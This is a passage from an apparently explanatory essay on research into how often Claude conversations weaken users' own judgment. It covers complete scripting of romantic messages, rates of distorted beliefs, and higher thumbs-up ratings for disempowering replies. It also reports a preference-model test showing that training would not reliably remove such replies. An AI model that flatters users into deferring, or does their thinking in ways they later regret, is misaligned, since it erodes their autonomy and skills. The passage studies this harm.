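Agreement within one level is a lenient test on a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate, severe). A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only on those that people had rated severe. The test also treats mild and moderate ratings as agreeing, although many of the study's results depend on the boundary between them.

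#### How often it happened

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations (about one in 1,300). The severe forms of the other two were rarer, but each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

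Rates this low are sensitive to small errors. In 100,000 conversations, the classifier would rate 76 as severe for reality distortion. If it wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 50 of the 76 would be false alarms. The researchers warn that their method gives a broad picture, not precise estimates.

The differences between topics are much larger, and therefore more informative. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5 percent of those about health or about society and culture. The figure was below 1 percent for software development, which made up around 40 percent of all use. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, since code seldom expresses the user's values.

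Signs of actual harm were rarer. Users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 percent of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. The researchers think the true rates are higher, because a user who regrets following Claude's advice may not come back to say so.

They also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common, especially from about June 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any one cause.

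#### Messages written for the user to send

Among conversations with moderate or severe action distortion potential, the most common pattern was complete scripting, in which Claude wrote something that the user apparently used unchanged. The most common subject was personal relationships.

One group of users had Claude write their romantic messages, sometimes over more than a hundred exchanges. Claude supplied the exact wording, the emojis and the timing, such as waiting three or four hours before replying. They asked what to say, accepted the text with few or no changes, and came back for the next message. Similar patterns appeared in job applications, legal documents and break-ups.

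The summary of one group of about 50 cases describes users who regretted sending messages to partners, former partners or relatives and felt afterwards that the words weren't theirs. A model wrote these summaries, and phrases in them such as "it wasn't me" are illustrative, not exact quotations.

To answer a difficult message from a partner, a person usually has to work out what they feel and what they want to happen next. If Claude writes the reply, the user loses practice at writing and can also skip that thinking. But the log looks much the same when a user has already thought it through and only wants help with the wording. That user's message may express their values better than they could have alone.

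#### When losing a skill doesn't matter

Sharma and colleagues say that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them, or to act on it. As an example of a loss that isn't disempowering, they describe a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but now has GPS.

This is a sensible limit, and it fits the carpenter who doesn't want to get better at fractions. The definition could also include the learners in this research, even though the study's classifiers weren't designed to detect them. A programmer who can no longer tell whether code works has lost part of their ability to see their own situation accurately. Someone who wants to be able to program alone but hands every error to an assistant is arguably acting against their own values.

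### Why approval is a problem for training

Developers commonly train assistants partly on people's preferences. They collect judgments about which replies people like better, train a *preference model* to predict those judgments, and then train the assistant to write replies that this model scores highly. If people prefer replies that do their thinking for them, this training could make such replies more common.

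Sharma and colleagues found some evidence of this preference. Rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. This was true of all three kinds of disempowerment potential and consistent across topics, so kinder ratings from people who talk about relationships alone don't explain it.

The ratings don't show that people liked the disempowering part. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a reply that left the decision to them. Users who already admire Claude may be more likely both to defer to it and to give it a thumbs-up.

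The researchers then tested a preference model directly. They wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, for instance by ending with the user asking to be told what to do, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which replies were disempowering. The researchers then had the preference model choose the best reply from increasingly large sets.

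Suppose half the possible replies are disempowering and the preference model sees four. A model that always avoided disempowering replies would choose one only if all four were disempowering:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.06

So it would choose one about 6 percent of the time. A model that always preferred them would do so about 94 percent of the time, and a model with no preference would do so 50 percent of the time. With more replies to choose from, the 6 and 94 percent figures would move closer to 0 and 100 percent, and the 50 percent figure would stay the same.

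The real preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, behaved much like the indifferent one. Having it choose from more replies barely changed the share of disempowering replies. This is better than the users' ratings would suggest, but it means training with this model wouldn't reliably remove such replies.

The result may partly reflect mistakes by the judge. The researchers found that it sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference, and sometimes on replies with identical advice because one added a phrase like "but you know best". Random mistakes like these would make any preference model look more indifferent than it is. The prompts were also artificial and chosen to be difficult, so the test is weak evidence about ordinary conversations.

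### Are people misled, or do they want to defer?

Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations for the high ratings. Short-term approval may be a poor guide to people's long-term interests, in which case training on it would teach models the wrong behavior. Or people may have a lasting wish to defer, and the ratings reflect what they want.

The ratings from users who had already been harmed are weaker evidence for the first explanation than they seem. Conversations in which users had acted against their values got far fewer thumbs-up than average, but the classifier identified these conversations partly by signs of regret, so low ratings are unsurprising. Users who had adopted a distorted belief gave more thumbs-up than average, which fits the idea that people can't disapprove of a harm they haven't noticed.

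Learners can fail to notice harm too. If the Turkish pupils had rated the unrestricted chatbot after each session, their ratings would not have shown that it hurt their exam performance, so even honest approval can be misleading.

Users also seem to want to defer. They mostly asked for the verdicts and scripts they received and seldom pushed back. Someone who hates writing birthday messages may never regret having Claude write them. The researchers accept that deferring isn't harmful in itself.

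Ratings given during or right after a chat can't separate the two explanations, because users would give a thumbs-up under either. Developers could ask the same people again a month later, after the message has had its effect or the exam is over. If they still approved, that would suggest a settled wish to defer, although some wouldn't know they had lost a skill unless they had tried the task alone. The right explanation probably varies by user and task.

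Immediate ratings are a problem whichever explanation is more common. A thumbs-up measures immediate approval, which OpenAI warns against optimising for, while Anthropic's standard is what a person would endorse on reflection.

### Does any assistant raise the flag itself?

None of these studies shows an assistant telling a user, unprompted, that it has been doing their thinking. Badawi's reviewers rated how directive replies were, and the closest behavior in those results is Claude's use of open questions. But asking a client how they feel about a decision would not tell them if Claude had made their last four decisions.

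The notes in Maier's experiment did describe the pattern to users, but they came from a system the researchers built for that purpose. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could check in with users from time to time, as people do in relationships, but only as future work.

The study's classifiers suggest that a model can roughly identify heavy delegation by reading a transcript. An assistant would have to do this during the conversation, while also answering the question. It would also need different criteria, because the study's first filter would probably discard a learner's programming errors as technical.

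Researchers could test an assistant directly, and fairly simply, by giving it two conversations like those of the Python learner and the broken checkout and checking whether it comments only in the first. The second conversation is needed because an assistant that always commented would get a perfect score on the first alone.

Passing such a test may require developers to change how they collect ratings. Someone who compares two replies right after reading them may well prefer the one without a comment about practice, even if they would be glad of the comment later, when they have to write a program alone.
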